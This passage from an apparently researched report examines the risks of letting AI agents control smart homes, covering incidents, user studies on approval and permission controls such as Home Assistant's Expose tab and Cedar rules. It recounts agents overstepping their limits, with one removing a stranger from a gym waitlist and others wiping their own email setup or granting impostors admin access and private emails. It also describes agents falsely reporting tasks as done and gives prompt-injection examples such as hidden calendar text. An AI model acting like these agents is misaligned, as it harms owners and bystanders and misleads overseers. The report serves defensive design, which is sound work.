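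Accounts differ on what Andrew had asked for. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked the agent to move him up the list. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that he only asked whether there was a way to do it. In that version, the agent answered his question by trying it on a real person. A home agent could similarly open the garage when someone asks, "Can you open the garage from here?"

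The stranger lost a place on the waiting list, according to the agent's own message, although some reports say it was a place in the class. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the gym's software would have prevented this if it had checked that the booking belonged to the person cancelling it. Andrew had no control over that check. Limiting the agent to his own account didn't help, because the gym's system didn't enforce the limit. He could have required his approval before every cancellation, provided that ordinary software enforced the rule so the model could not skip it.

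### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

A missing ownership check also caused a much larger exposure in February 2026. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and to write an app that used his own vacuum's access token.

DJI's servers accepted that token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Azdoufal could watch live video, turn on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*. TechSpot counts about 6,700 vacuums, or more than 10,000 devices including DJI's portable power stations.

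Azdoufal reported the flaw to The Verge instead of exploiting it, so the known harm is the exposure itself. TechRadar noted that DJI told reporters it was patching the problem. Refusing to connect an agent would not have protected the vacuums' owners, who could have prevented the exposure only by keeping the vacuums offline or not buying one with a camera.

The coding assistant did what Azdoufal asked and did not create the flaw, but it made his investigation easier. Someone with less skill and worse intentions could get similar help, so AI can increase the risk even to a home that has no AI agent.

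### Six agents and twenty researchers

News reports tend to record the most striking failures and give little detail about how the agent was set up. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed agents more closely in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six OpenClaw agents, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6, and invited twenty AI researchers to interact with them for two weeks and try to break them.

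Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service where it could talk to its owner and other people. It could run almost any command on its machine and edit any of its own files, including its instructions. None of the agents controlled household devices. The researchers set out to show which failures were possible and did not measure how often they occurred.

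Many of the tests concerned people other than the agent's owner. In a home, these could be a guest, a child or someone sending a message from outside.

| What the outsider tried | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Claimed to be in a hurry and asked for a list of recent emails | Listed 124 emails, then handed over the text of nine that had nothing to do with him |
| Asked directly for a Social Security number in an email | Refused |
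| Asked for the whole email instead | Sent it, including the number and bank details |
| Took the owner's display name in an existing chat | Noticed that the account was different and refused |
| Used the same name in a new private chat | Deleted its memory files and gave the impostor administrative access |
| Edited a set of rules that the agent had agreed to follow | Removed people from the chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down |
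| Hid orders in an image, in encoded text and in fake system settings | Refused |

The agents usually refused requests that looked suspicious but complied with harmful ones that looked routine. This would protect a front door poorly, because a request such as "let the plumber in" looks routine even when it is harmful. The agents also could not reliably tell who was giving them instructions. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions, but this works only on Discord, and a household agent may take requests from a smart speaker, a phone and several messaging apps.

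The refusals are some evidence that agents can resist attacks. In one series of tests, an agent rejected more than 14 variations of a fake system command. But several researchers failed to impersonate an owner until one of them thought of opening a new chat. A householder who sees an agent refuse in one or two tests therefore learns little about what a persistent attacker could do.

### Destructive actions and false reports

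The most destructive action began when Natalie Shapira emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash and asked it to keep the password secret. She later asked Ash to delete the email, but it had no tool for that. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked her to confirm, and she did, twice. Ash then wiped the email setup on its own machine, and Ash's owner had to reinstall it.

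A confirmation step would normally prevent this kind of damage, but here the agent requested confirmation from Shapira, who was not its owner. A home system's prompt, "Are you sure you want to unlock the door?", gives no protection if the person trying to get in is the one who answers it. The prompt has to go to the owner's phone or somewhere else a visitor can't reach.

Ash also reported that it had deleted the secret. Its owner checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. Shapira and colleagues saw several such false reports of completion. An agent that reports that a door is locked may also be wrong, so an owner should check the lock's own app or sensor before going to bed.

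Other failures were less dramatic but might be more common in a house. When asked to monitor a file, Ash started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. Two agents told to reply to each other did so for at least nine days. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, although an update to OpenClaw during the study fixed part of the problem. Someone who wants an agent to turn off a heater at midnight would do better to have it set the heater's own timer, and then to check that timer.

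The study's conditions were harsher than those in most homes, because the researchers were trying to cause trouble and the agents had far more freedom than a cautious owner would allow. Most of the worst failures involved Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, but both Claude agents also carried out commands for people who didn't own them. The results can't show which model is safer, because the researchers didn't give all the agents the same tests.

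### How many agents are exposed

An attacker who can reach an agent's controls over the internet may not need to trick it through email. Futurism reported that the security company Gen Threat Labs found more than 18,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to attack, and that almost 15% of them, or about 2,700, contained malicious instructions.

The article gives no method for either figure. Researchers usually produce such counts by scanning internet addresses for a program's characteristic response. Such a scan can include test machines, and it may not show whether a password protects the agent or whether the agent controls a lock. Gen also sells security software, so it benefits when people worry about unprotected agents. The count is reasonable evidence that many people have set up OpenClaw carelessly, but it doesn't establish how many homes are at risk.

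### Supermarket freezers at 50 degrees

Attacks on European supermarkets in autumn 2026 give a better idea of the damage that remote control of ordinary equipment can do. On the night of 11 October, attackers got into the controllers that run refrigerators and freezers in French stores. Contractors use these controllers to check temperatures over the internet. According to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*, the attackers changed the settings and ran defrosting, a normal function, for so long that it heated the equipment and caused damage.

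The attack affected about 700 stores. NDTV Profit's *France Supermarkets Hit By Cyberattack As Hackers Raise Fridge Temperatures To 50°C* reported that some refrigeration units reached 50°C and stayed there for around six hours. One manager in Normandy threw away €3,000 worth of food. The head of Intermarché, the chain with the most affected stores, estimated that the attack could cost tens of millions of euros nationwide. Even €20 million would come to about €29,000 per store, nearly ten times the Normandy manager's food loss, but the estimate also covers damaged equipment and lost business.

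The extent of the fires is less certain. Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026), an AFP report, quotes the Paris prosecutor's office referring to "the outbreak of fires" as well as lost food. Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food* says Intermarché's parent company had heard of no fires at its own stores, although some stores reportedly had smoke from overheated equipment.

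Similar attacks followed in at least nine countries in early November. At a shop in Stockholm, someone set the refrigerators and freezers to 50°C at about two in the morning, and the staff didn't notice for hours. Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe* reported that a Belgian butcher lost about €15,000 worth of meat. Technicians in Belgium spent the night disconnecting units from the network.

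Nobody has shown that AI played any part in the attacks. Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site, states that there is no evidence of it in either wave. The site is a weak source for a negative claim, but the claim fits the official position. According to Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack*, French authorities had not identified the attackers or how they got in, so they couldn't rule AI out either. Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe's Supermarkets* reported after the second wave that the method was still not publicly known.

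Danfoss, the Danish company that made many of the controllers, said most of the affected ones were old models that no longer received security updates. Many homes also contain connected devices that their makers have stopped updating. A household would lose less food than a supermarket, but someone in it may depend on insulin kept in the fridge. The attacks also show that a single weakness in a popular product can affect hundreds of buildings in one night. An agent allowed to change a freezer's temperature could do the same damage in one kitchen, by mistake or because of a hidden instruction, even if the freezer had no flaw.

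### Who pays

No report mentions compensation for the gym customer or for the man who came to collect the keyboard.

Users in the United States may have little recourse when an agent causes a loss. Douglas Wood, an attorney who discussed overspending agents with CBS News, said that federal law would not protect someone from losses if they had authorised an agent to use their credit card. The user can't sue the agent, because it isn't a legal entity, and can only cut off its access once the harm is done. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" data that an agent has already seen.

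Wood did not discuss whether a user could sue the company that made the agent, or whether a burgled housemate could sue the user. Meta warns that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions". If an agent unlocked a door, its maker could also point to the permissions the user had granted, as Meta did over Robb's address. It is unclear how far the terms of service for Muse or OpenAI's dots limit the companies' liability for damage to a home.

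It is also unclear how insurers would treat such a claim. Some home policies pay for theft only if there are signs of forced entry, and a burglar who walks through a door an agent unlocked leaves none. Before connecting a lock, an owner could ask the insurer in writing whether the policy would cover such a theft.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that runs on a company's servers. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can relax the burden of proving defect or causation when the technology makes this excessively difficult.

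The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. If a defective agent turned on an oven and started a kitchen fire, the owner might well have a claim. Robb and the owners of the Romo vacuums probably would not, because neither a breach of privacy alone nor a lost place in a queue counts. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business, which may leave users of a program such as OpenClaw with nobody to claim against. Anyone who intends to claim should save the hub's log and the agent's conversation history before resetting the hub or the agent.

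## Surveys and user studies: what people gain and how they grant access

Owners have to weigh these risks against the benefits, but most of the measured benefits come from technology that doesn't use a language model. Voice control helps some disabled people do more for themselves, and automated heating sometimes saves energy. Neither finding shows how much an AI agent would add.

### Voice control for disabled and older people

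In 2018, researchers at the University of Maryland and the University of Washington analysed 346 Amazon reviews of the Echo speaker that mentioned a user with a disability. They also interviewed 16 people with visual impairments who used such speakers at home. Some reviewers described controlling lights and other devices without help, which is a large benefit for someone who would otherwise have to call a carer. But reviewers aren't a random sample, and people who soon gave up on the speaker may never have reviewed it.

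A later study by some of the same researchers put Echo speakers in the homes of seven older adults who rarely used computers. Over three weeks, the participants kept using the speakers to look up information, much of it about health. They had expected reminders and timers to be useful but seldom used them. One reason was that they doubted these features would work reliably, and people with that doubt probably wouldn't trust a speaker to control an oven either.

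The speakers in both studies ran older speech software that handled a limited range of requests, so none of these benefits depended on a language model.

### Heating and electricity

Nest, which makes a thermostat that learns a household's habits, reported in 2015 that the device saved about 10% to 12% of heating energy on average. The company had an interest in that result, and people who buy such a thermostat may be unusually keen to save. In 2022, a team of economists published two experiments that reduced this problem by installing smart thermostats in randomly chosen homes. Over 18 months, they found little evidence of any savings, and they concluded that residents' behaviour had reduced the savings. An agent that makes it easier to ask for more heat could reduce them further, although it might also find savings that a schedule misses.

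For many household jobs, simpler technology already does most of the work:

| Job | What works without a language model | What a language model might add |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on a lamp from bed | A fixed spoken phrase | Understanding a request in the person's own words |
| Turning down the heating in an empty home | A timer or motion sensor | Little, unless the household's plans change often |
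| Charging a car when electricity is cheap | A timer | Comparing tariffs and allowing for unusual trips |
| Letting in a visitor without getting up | An app or, with some locks, a phrase and a PIN | Working out which door to open and for how long |
| Setting up a new routine | An owner who knows the hub's settings | A draft for someone who doesn't, which still needs checking |

An agent may help most with energy tariffs, because many people find them baffling. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would represent their views on household energy. One participant said she would be "quite happy to let AI go ahead and find the best" tariff, but all 12 initially preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. Some could imagine giving it more freedom as it earned their trust.

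Fell then compared each agent's answers with its owner's in five scenarios, including ones about car charging and power interruptions. Most participants had come to feel their agents represented them well, but the answers matched only some of the time. The agents were also more decisive than their owners and differed less from one another. Fell argues that helping to design an agent can make people trust it too much. With 12 participants, the study can't show how common this is, but it is a reason not to treat an owner's satisfaction as proof that an agent is doing what she wants.

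### Who may use which device

The person who connects an agent is often not the only one who talks to it. *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 425 online workers in the United States about who should be able to use household devices. Each participant considered one of 22 functions, such as switching lights or seeing whether a door was locked, and decided whether each of six people should be able to use it always, sometimes or never.

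| Person | Participants who would always allow access, averaged over the functions |
|---|---|
| Spouse | 93.5% |
| Visiting family member | 18.1% |
| Babysitter | 10.3% |
| Eight-year-old child | 8.3% |
| Neighbour | 0.7% |

The sixth person, a 16-year-old, got more access than the eight-year-old to 12 of the 17 functions for which He and colleagues compared the two.

The answers also varied between functions of the same device. People were much more willing to let others play music through a voice assistant than order goods through it. Even for a spouse, only 68.4% would always allow deleting the smart lock's activity log. A single switch that gives a person or an agent access to the whole speaker or lock doesn't let users make these distinctions.

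These percentages are less precise than they look, because the 425 people were spread over 22 functions and only about 19 considered each one. The 68.4% figure, for example, represents about 13 people. The averages in the table are more reliable than the figures for any single function.

Many participants wanted access to depend on the circumstances. Of those asked, two-thirds would sometimes let a babysitter answer the doorbell, typically because the parents would be out. But the default rules that He and colleagues drew from the survey would bar visitors, including babysitters, from every function of locks, doors and cameras. A household that adopted those rules would have to make exceptions, and an agent would need to know who was asking. This is a serious problem because the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could not reliably tell their owners from other people.

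People may also want more elaborate rules than they are willing to maintain. *Optimistic Access Control for the Smart Home*, by Malkin, Luo and colleagues, describes an earlier month-long trial in seven Seattle homes of an app that could limit access by person and location. Most people stopped using the controls and relied on trust.

Malkin and colleagues therefore proposed a looser system. Anyone in the house can start using a device by scanning a code on it, but existing users receive a notification and can remove the newcomer. In surveys of 604 people, about 20% preferred this approach to existing methods, rising to almost 40% for some uses, such as letting people review camera recordings if the person recorded is told. Respondents were judging a description of the system and had not used it.

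### When trust in a partner is misplaced

Giving a spouse full access suits most of the people He and colleagues surveyed, but it would be a dangerous default in an abusive relationship, as the Sydney Tesla case shows.

Malkin and colleagues acknowledge that their system may fail in abusive relationships, because it relies on people caring about being found out. Its notifications could also tell an abuser when his partner is using a device, and he might then remove her access. The system is also weaker against one-time visitors, who may never have to face the household again.

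In their survey, He and colleagues didn't ask about former partners or housemates, so their results don't show what people would want in a shared flat or after a separation. People answering such surveys also usually imagine being in charge of the devices, and a babysitter might have a different view of who should have access to the camera.

### What people say they would delegate

Newer surveys cover agents directly. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it). Travel had the highest average, 2.40, and mental health the lowest, 1.51. Household tasks, which included adjusting the lights and heating, averaged 2.09, or about "a moderate amount". Overall,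 people wanted the AI to do all of the task in 15% of ratings and none of it in 16%.

People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more, as did those who had already used AI for the task. Privacy worries made no measurable difference to this once the researchers had accounted for trust and other factors. Respondents generally trusted a human worker, or a person working with AI, more than an agent alone.

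Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want agents to do much of the work while a person keeps the final say. Some answers support this, such as one from a person who wanted the agent to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming". But people explicitly asked for review, approval or the power to overrule the agent in only 8.8% of the usable written answers. Others may have taken such control for granted, but designers can't assume that users will ask for it.

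This sample was much friendlier to AI than the public is. Everyone in it had used AI, and 62% viewed it positively. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a representative survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half never use chatbots. Four in ten expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years. About a third own a smart speaker, but only one in ten has a thermostat with AI features.

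Survey questions about payments may be a better guide to how people would treat locks than questions about lamps, because payments and locks both involve losses that are hard to reverse. The answers depend heavily on the wording. TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* reported that 74% of more than 25,000 consumers surveyed by the consultancy Accenture would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, but only 32% would let it make the final decision. Blockport's *74% Trust AI to Shop, 9% Allow Fully Autonomous Purchases* reports that 9% allow purchases without any human involvement. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that three-quarters of online adults in the US, UK and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent buying and paying by itself, even within limits they had set.

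A company could therefore use the same Accenture survey to claim either that most people trust agents with their money or that hardly anyone does. It is unclear how many people would let an agent unlock the front door or operate their car. PYMNTS (2026) put interest in help with "home maintenance" at 68%, but that is weak evidence that people would allow either.

Even reports of past behaviour vary widely. EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026) found that 16% of people across 23 markets had used AI that acted on their behalf in the previous six months. The software company Storable put the share at 64% among 1,000 employed US adults. The surveys covered different countries, and Storable's excluded people without jobs, which could explain part of the gap. People may also disagree about what counts as an AI acting for them.

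### What people do when software asks for approval

Most of the evidence on real approvals comes from programmers who use Claude Code, the coding assistant that helped expose the DJI vacuums. Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked for approval before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

That figure alone doesn't prove that they were careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were safe and useful. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

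The rate also fell as testers saw more requests, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. But even testers who had seen few requests missed most of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the check had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, barely better than the check alone.

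The testers may have paid less attention than usual because they knew they were in a study and had none of their own files at stake. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most approval requests with its automated check. Despite these reasons for caution, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss.

People can look more closely when a request is worth considering. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands. Users may have rejected plans because they wanted something different, so the difference doesn't show that they were better at spotting danger.

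Many users stop the agent from asking for permission. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that the share rose to more than 40% by the time users had run about 750 sessions.

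Growing trust is one explanation, but some users may have been changing a default they disliked, a caveat from Anthropic that appears in The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They may have been watching the overall work instead of checking each step. Users can interrupt a long coding task, but an unlock command finishes before anyone can intervene.

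Automatic approval has contributed to damage outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving coding agents and users' files. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear. The counts include only reported problems, so they don't measure how often automatic approval causes one.

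### An experiment with people who don't write software

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent that handled email, a trip to the airport and other errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for those tasks, and seven went beyond them. Every request described the action in plain language.

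One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. Participants in a third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The table compares the group that decided every action with the group that set rules. The last column includes only requests that reached a participant because of an "ask" rule.

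| Action beyond the task | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved under an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
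| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 67% |

The public post matters for a home, because it tells burglars that the owner is away.

People who set rules in advance were not better protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. Counting the actions stopped by "never" rules, they blocked about 40% of unnecessary actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the saving in total time was too small to be sure of.

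People who chose "never" for private data didn't see those requests, so a more permissive group answered them, which could explain part of the higher approval rate. It can't explain much of the result for spending, where 31 of the 35 people chose "ask". The groups may also have differed in other ways, because Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later instead of assigning everyone at random.

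Not every approval was a mistake, since a participant might reasonably have wanted the insurance even though the task didn't call for it. But people's choices during the simulated day matched the preferences they had given beforehand only about three-quarters of the time. All three groups reported feeling in control, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how many unnecessary actions they had stopped.

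### From programmers to a front door

Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, and may face dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day. A household would see far fewer if its agent asked only about high-consequence devices. The earlier worked example had 146 such commands a year, or fewer than three a week. At that rate, fatigue should be a much smaller problem, unless the agent also asks about low-consequence devices such as lamps.

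A question like "Unlock the front door?" is also easier to understand than a line of code, but Yan's results suggest that plain language isn't enough. People who were asked about every action approved 40% of the unnecessary ones in a session of about 11 minutes. Those actions were mostly mild and looked helpful, so people might be more careful with a door. But an attacker could make the request look routine by timing it to match an expected delivery.

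The worked example used an assumed average hijacking cost of $20 a year for a household with a connected lock. If residents refused a hijacker's request 60% of the time, as Yan's most careful group did with unnecessary actions, the cost would fall to about $8. If they refused only 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, it would be about $17. Neither experiment involved a lock, so it is unclear which rate better predicts how people would respond to a request about their own front door.

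## Permissions: which settings limit an agent and how far they hold

People who approve an agent's requests one at a time let many bad ones through, as the experiments by Anthropic and Yan found. An owner can avoid some of those decisions by settling beforehand what the agent is able to do. From strongest to weakest, the main controls are:

1. Never connect the device, so the agent has no tool for it and no way into its account.
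2. Allow reading only, so the agent can report that a door is open but can't move it.
3. Allow a short list of actions within fixed bounds, such as setting the heating between 16 and 21 degrees.
4. Require confirmation, so a person has to approve each action.
5. Give the agent a written instruction, such as "never unlock the door".

Ordinary software can enforce the first three, whatever the model decides. Software can also make the agent wait for confirmation, but a person still has to recognise a bad request, and approval fatigue makes that less likely. A written instruction works only if the model follows it.

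This order is only a guide. A short list of allowed actions that includes "unlock the front door" is riskier than a request for approval. Read access to a bedroom camera is also a significant permission.

### Why a missing permission holds when an instruction may not

Suppose an owner has told her agent never to unlock a door. A stranger sends a calendar invitation with hidden text claiming that the owner has lifted the rule for a delivery at two o'clock. The agent's model will probably refuse, but nothing guarantees that, because it doesn't firmly separate her rule from the stranger's text.

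Now suppose the hub doesn't offer the lock to the agent. The invitation may still cause the model to write a tool call for the lock, but the hub checks the devices the agent can use, doesn't find the lock and returns an error. The stranger's wording can't affect that check because the hub only compares names. Software also enforced the restriction in the Oregon State deployment, which is why it held when the agent looked for a way around it.

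The difference grows with the number of attempts. As an invented example, say a written rule holds against 99% of hostile messages and each message is an independent attempt. The chance that at least one of 100 messages succeeds is:

**1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one message will often refuse a near copy. But attackers can learn from each refusal. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time (*The Attacker Moves Second*, discussed in Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*).

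A limit outside the model can still fail if the agent has another route to the device or can change the limit. For example, an agent that can write automations could create one that unlocks the side door at two o'clock. The hub would run it as one of its own routines, so a check on the agent's `lock.unlock` calls would not block it. Permission to edit automations can therefore let an agent use every device connected to the hub.

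### Home Assistant: selected devices or the whole hub

In Home Assistant, the owner uses a settings tab called Expose to choose which devices an assistant can reach. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* gives control of locks and garage doors as the reason for this step (Assist is the hub's built-in voice assistant). The owner can also share information about a device without exposing its controls. Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 8* (2024) suggests leaving out a door lock and exposing only the sensor that detects whether the door is closed. The agent can then answer "Is the back door shut?" but can't unlock the door or tell the owner whether it's locked.

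This list limits an outside app such as Claude only if the owner connects the app through the Home Assistant address ending in `/api/mcp/assist`, which reaches only exposed devices. The main address of a new set-up also offers the broader tools and any tools that integrations add later, so an agent's access can grow without another decision by the owner.

*Home Assistant ouvre grand les portes de votre maison à ChatGPT*, Clubic's article on the October 2026 update that introduced one-click set-up, says that devices remain subject to the permissions configured in Home Assistant. According to Home Assistant's documentation, the Expose tab restricts only the narrower set of tools, and the broader set reaches everything.

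The narrow address worked as described when a journalist tested it at home, though the test involved no attack. In Clubic's *J'ai laissé une IA prendre le contrôle de ma maison connectée*, Claude found no devices through the address until the journalist exposed three office lamps, which Claude then switched off and on.

The list of exposed devices may not start out empty in every home. Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* describes every device as opt-in, but a user in *WTH Are all new entities exposed to Assist by default*, a thread on Home Assistant's forum, complained that each new device appeared in Assist automatically. In a second thread, *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, Linwood expected neither of two door locks to be exposed but found that one was. Both threads may describe older versions, but an owner should still check the Expose tab after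 adding a device.

She can also make the connection read-only, but that option is off by default and applies only to the main address. To let Claude read selected devices without controlling them, she would have to use that address, limit it to the Device control tools and turn on read-only. If she turned on read-only but left the broader tools available, Claude could still read the logs and history of the whole house.

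The Expose list for Assist also applies to outside apps that use the Device control tools. If a family exposes the back-door lock so that a grandparent can lock it by voice, Claude may be able to operate it too. To avoid this, the family could leave the lock off the list and make the fixed phrase "lock the back door" a trigger. Home Assistant's *Ollama* explains that, when the model runs on a computer at home, the hub first checks whether a sentence matches one of the owner's triggers. If it does, the model never receives the sentence.

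A broad access token bypasses much of this. Home Assistant's long-lived tokens last ten years and let a program act as the user who created them, so a token from an administrator's account gives the program an administrator's powers. *Brand New Claude.ai & ChatGPT integration (ha-mcp)* describes an unofficial server that can also change automations. In one example, it pauses the evening music for three days by disabling a routine and adding another to restart it later. According to Glama, a directory of such servers, one version treats a secret web address as the credential unless the owner requires a login. Without that login, anyone who obtains the address could use the server.

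### Google, Amazon and the front door

In September 2026, Google announced Home MCP, which lets outside agents such as ChatGPT, Claude and OpenClaw control Google Home. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* that door locks stay off limits, and according to Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude*, the agents can't unlock connected doors. Google set this limit for its users in its own service rather than in the agent's instructions, so a hostile email shouldn't be able to remove it.

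The block may not cover other ways into a house, such as a garage door or a motorised window. The 2024 warning that Willison quoted also applied to some actions on gates, cameras and garage doors, but reports on Home MCP mention only locks and unlocking. The block covers only commands that pass through Google, so if a lock is also connected to Home Assistant, an agent with the broad tools there could still open it.

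Google lets agents read much more. Clubic's *Google Home s'ouvre à ChatGPT et Claude* reported that agents can see summaries of camera activity, though the household's manager has to give separate consent before agents can use Google's recognition of familiar faces. Agents can also query past device states and event logs, according to Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move*. This lets an agent answer "What happened while I was out?", but the same history shows when the house is usually empty. An agent that can read it and also send messages could tell a burglar those times without ever operating the lock.

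Each agent needs the user's authorisation before it can connect. Early access is limited to US users who subscribe to a $20-a-month plan and create a project on Google's cloud service for developers. These requirements should keep most casual users out for now. Google's product manager warned that, depending on the agent, connecting it "can result in unexpected or even undesired behavior".

Amazon's older Alexa couldn't unlock doors by voice until the owner turned the feature on in the Alexa app and chose a PIN. Users then had to say the PIN to unlock a door, but not to lock it. Anyone within earshot can learn a spoken PIN, but the sender of a hostile email wouldn't normally know it. It is unclear whether Alexa+ applies this rule to every kind of request, or how it restricts an agent's access to cameras.

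### What Claude, ChatGPT, Muse and dots add

An agent's own permission settings can allow more than they appear to. The broad set of tools in Home Assistant includes one named "Call action". If someone chooses "always allow" for this tool in Claude while dimming a lamp, Claude may also be able to control the front door without asking again, because both commands go through the same tool.

In ChatGPT, the owner adds Home Assistant as a plugin after accepting a warning. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to custom tools in 2025, it required confirmation by default for any tool that its maker had not labelled read-only. That protection depends on accurate labels. Home Assistant's own read-only option also depends on them, but it withholds every tool not labelled read-only instead of relying on the agent to ask for confirmation.

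To keep Muse from operating a lock, an owner has to withhold the lock maker's connector, the lock account's password and any way to reset that password, because without the connector Muse can still use the maker's website. Users should also avoid "always allow" for messages, since that setting let Muse give out Robb's address. Unless Meta says otherwise, an owner should assume that Muse won't ask before it operates a garage door.

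Little is known about how dots handle household tools. A user could avoid this uncertainty by not connecting Home Assistant to the ChatGPT account that the dot belongs to.

Limits on the hub have an advantage over all these settings because they apply to every agent that connects through it and stay in place when an AI company changes its app.

### Windley's rules in Cedar

An owner may want a finer limit than a list of devices, such as heating the bedroom only in the evening. Windley proposes writing such limits in Cedar, an open-source language for permission rules that came from Amazon. When the agent proposes a tool call, software describes it to Cedar in four parts:

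- who is asking, in this case the agent
- the action, such as `climate.set_temperature`
- the device
- the circumstances, such as the hour and whether the owner is home

Cedar then allows the call if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it, and otherwise denies it.

One of Windley's Cedar rules lets the agent set the temperature of the bedroom unit only when the owner is home and the time is between 6 pm and midnight. If the owner is watching television in the basement at 9 pm, Cedar allows the agent to warm the bedroom. At 2 am this rule doesn't permit it, however good a reason the model gives.

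Windley meant his rules as simple illustrations, and an owner who copied them all would leave gaps. The evening rule doesn't limit the temperature, so the agent could request 35 degrees. A broader rule lets the agent set the temperature of every "comfort device" at any time. If the bedroom unit belongs to that group, the agent can still heat the room at two in the morning, because Cedar allows a call if even one rule permits it.

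The garage rule forbids an action called `garage.open_door`, but the matching Home Assistant command on Windley's list is `cover.open_cover`, which also opens blinds. Cedar would still deny that command by default. But if the owner later permitted it to open the blinds, without limiting the permission to them, the agent could open the garage too.

Where the check runs also matters. In Windley's demonstration, the agent's own software consults Cedar. An agent that can edit its own files, as those in the study by Shapira and colleagues could, might remove the check or send commands straight to the hub. Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues for putting the rules at a gateway that the agent's tool calls pass through. Amazon sells a product that does this, so he has an interest in the idea. But his reasoning is sound if only the gateway holds the hub's access token, because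 the agent then has no credential for reaching the hub another way.

Amazon's product can also turn ordinary language into Cedar rules. An owner would have to check the result, because a mistranslated rule is enforced as strictly as a correct one.

Windley (2026), in *Agentic AI and Dynamic Authorization*, recommends also telling the agent about the limits in advance so it can plan within them, while software still checks every action. This is a good use for a written instruction, because an agent that follows it wastes less time on commands that will fail, and the software still blocks those commands if the agent doesn't follow it.

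Most people won't want to write Cedar rules, but they can get much of the same protection from the Expose tab and a few carefully written scripts.

### A confirmation that is hard to misuse

Some people will still want an agent to help with a lock, perhaps because a resident can't easily reach the door. Confirmation then becomes the main protection, so it has to work even when the agent is acting on a stranger's instructions.

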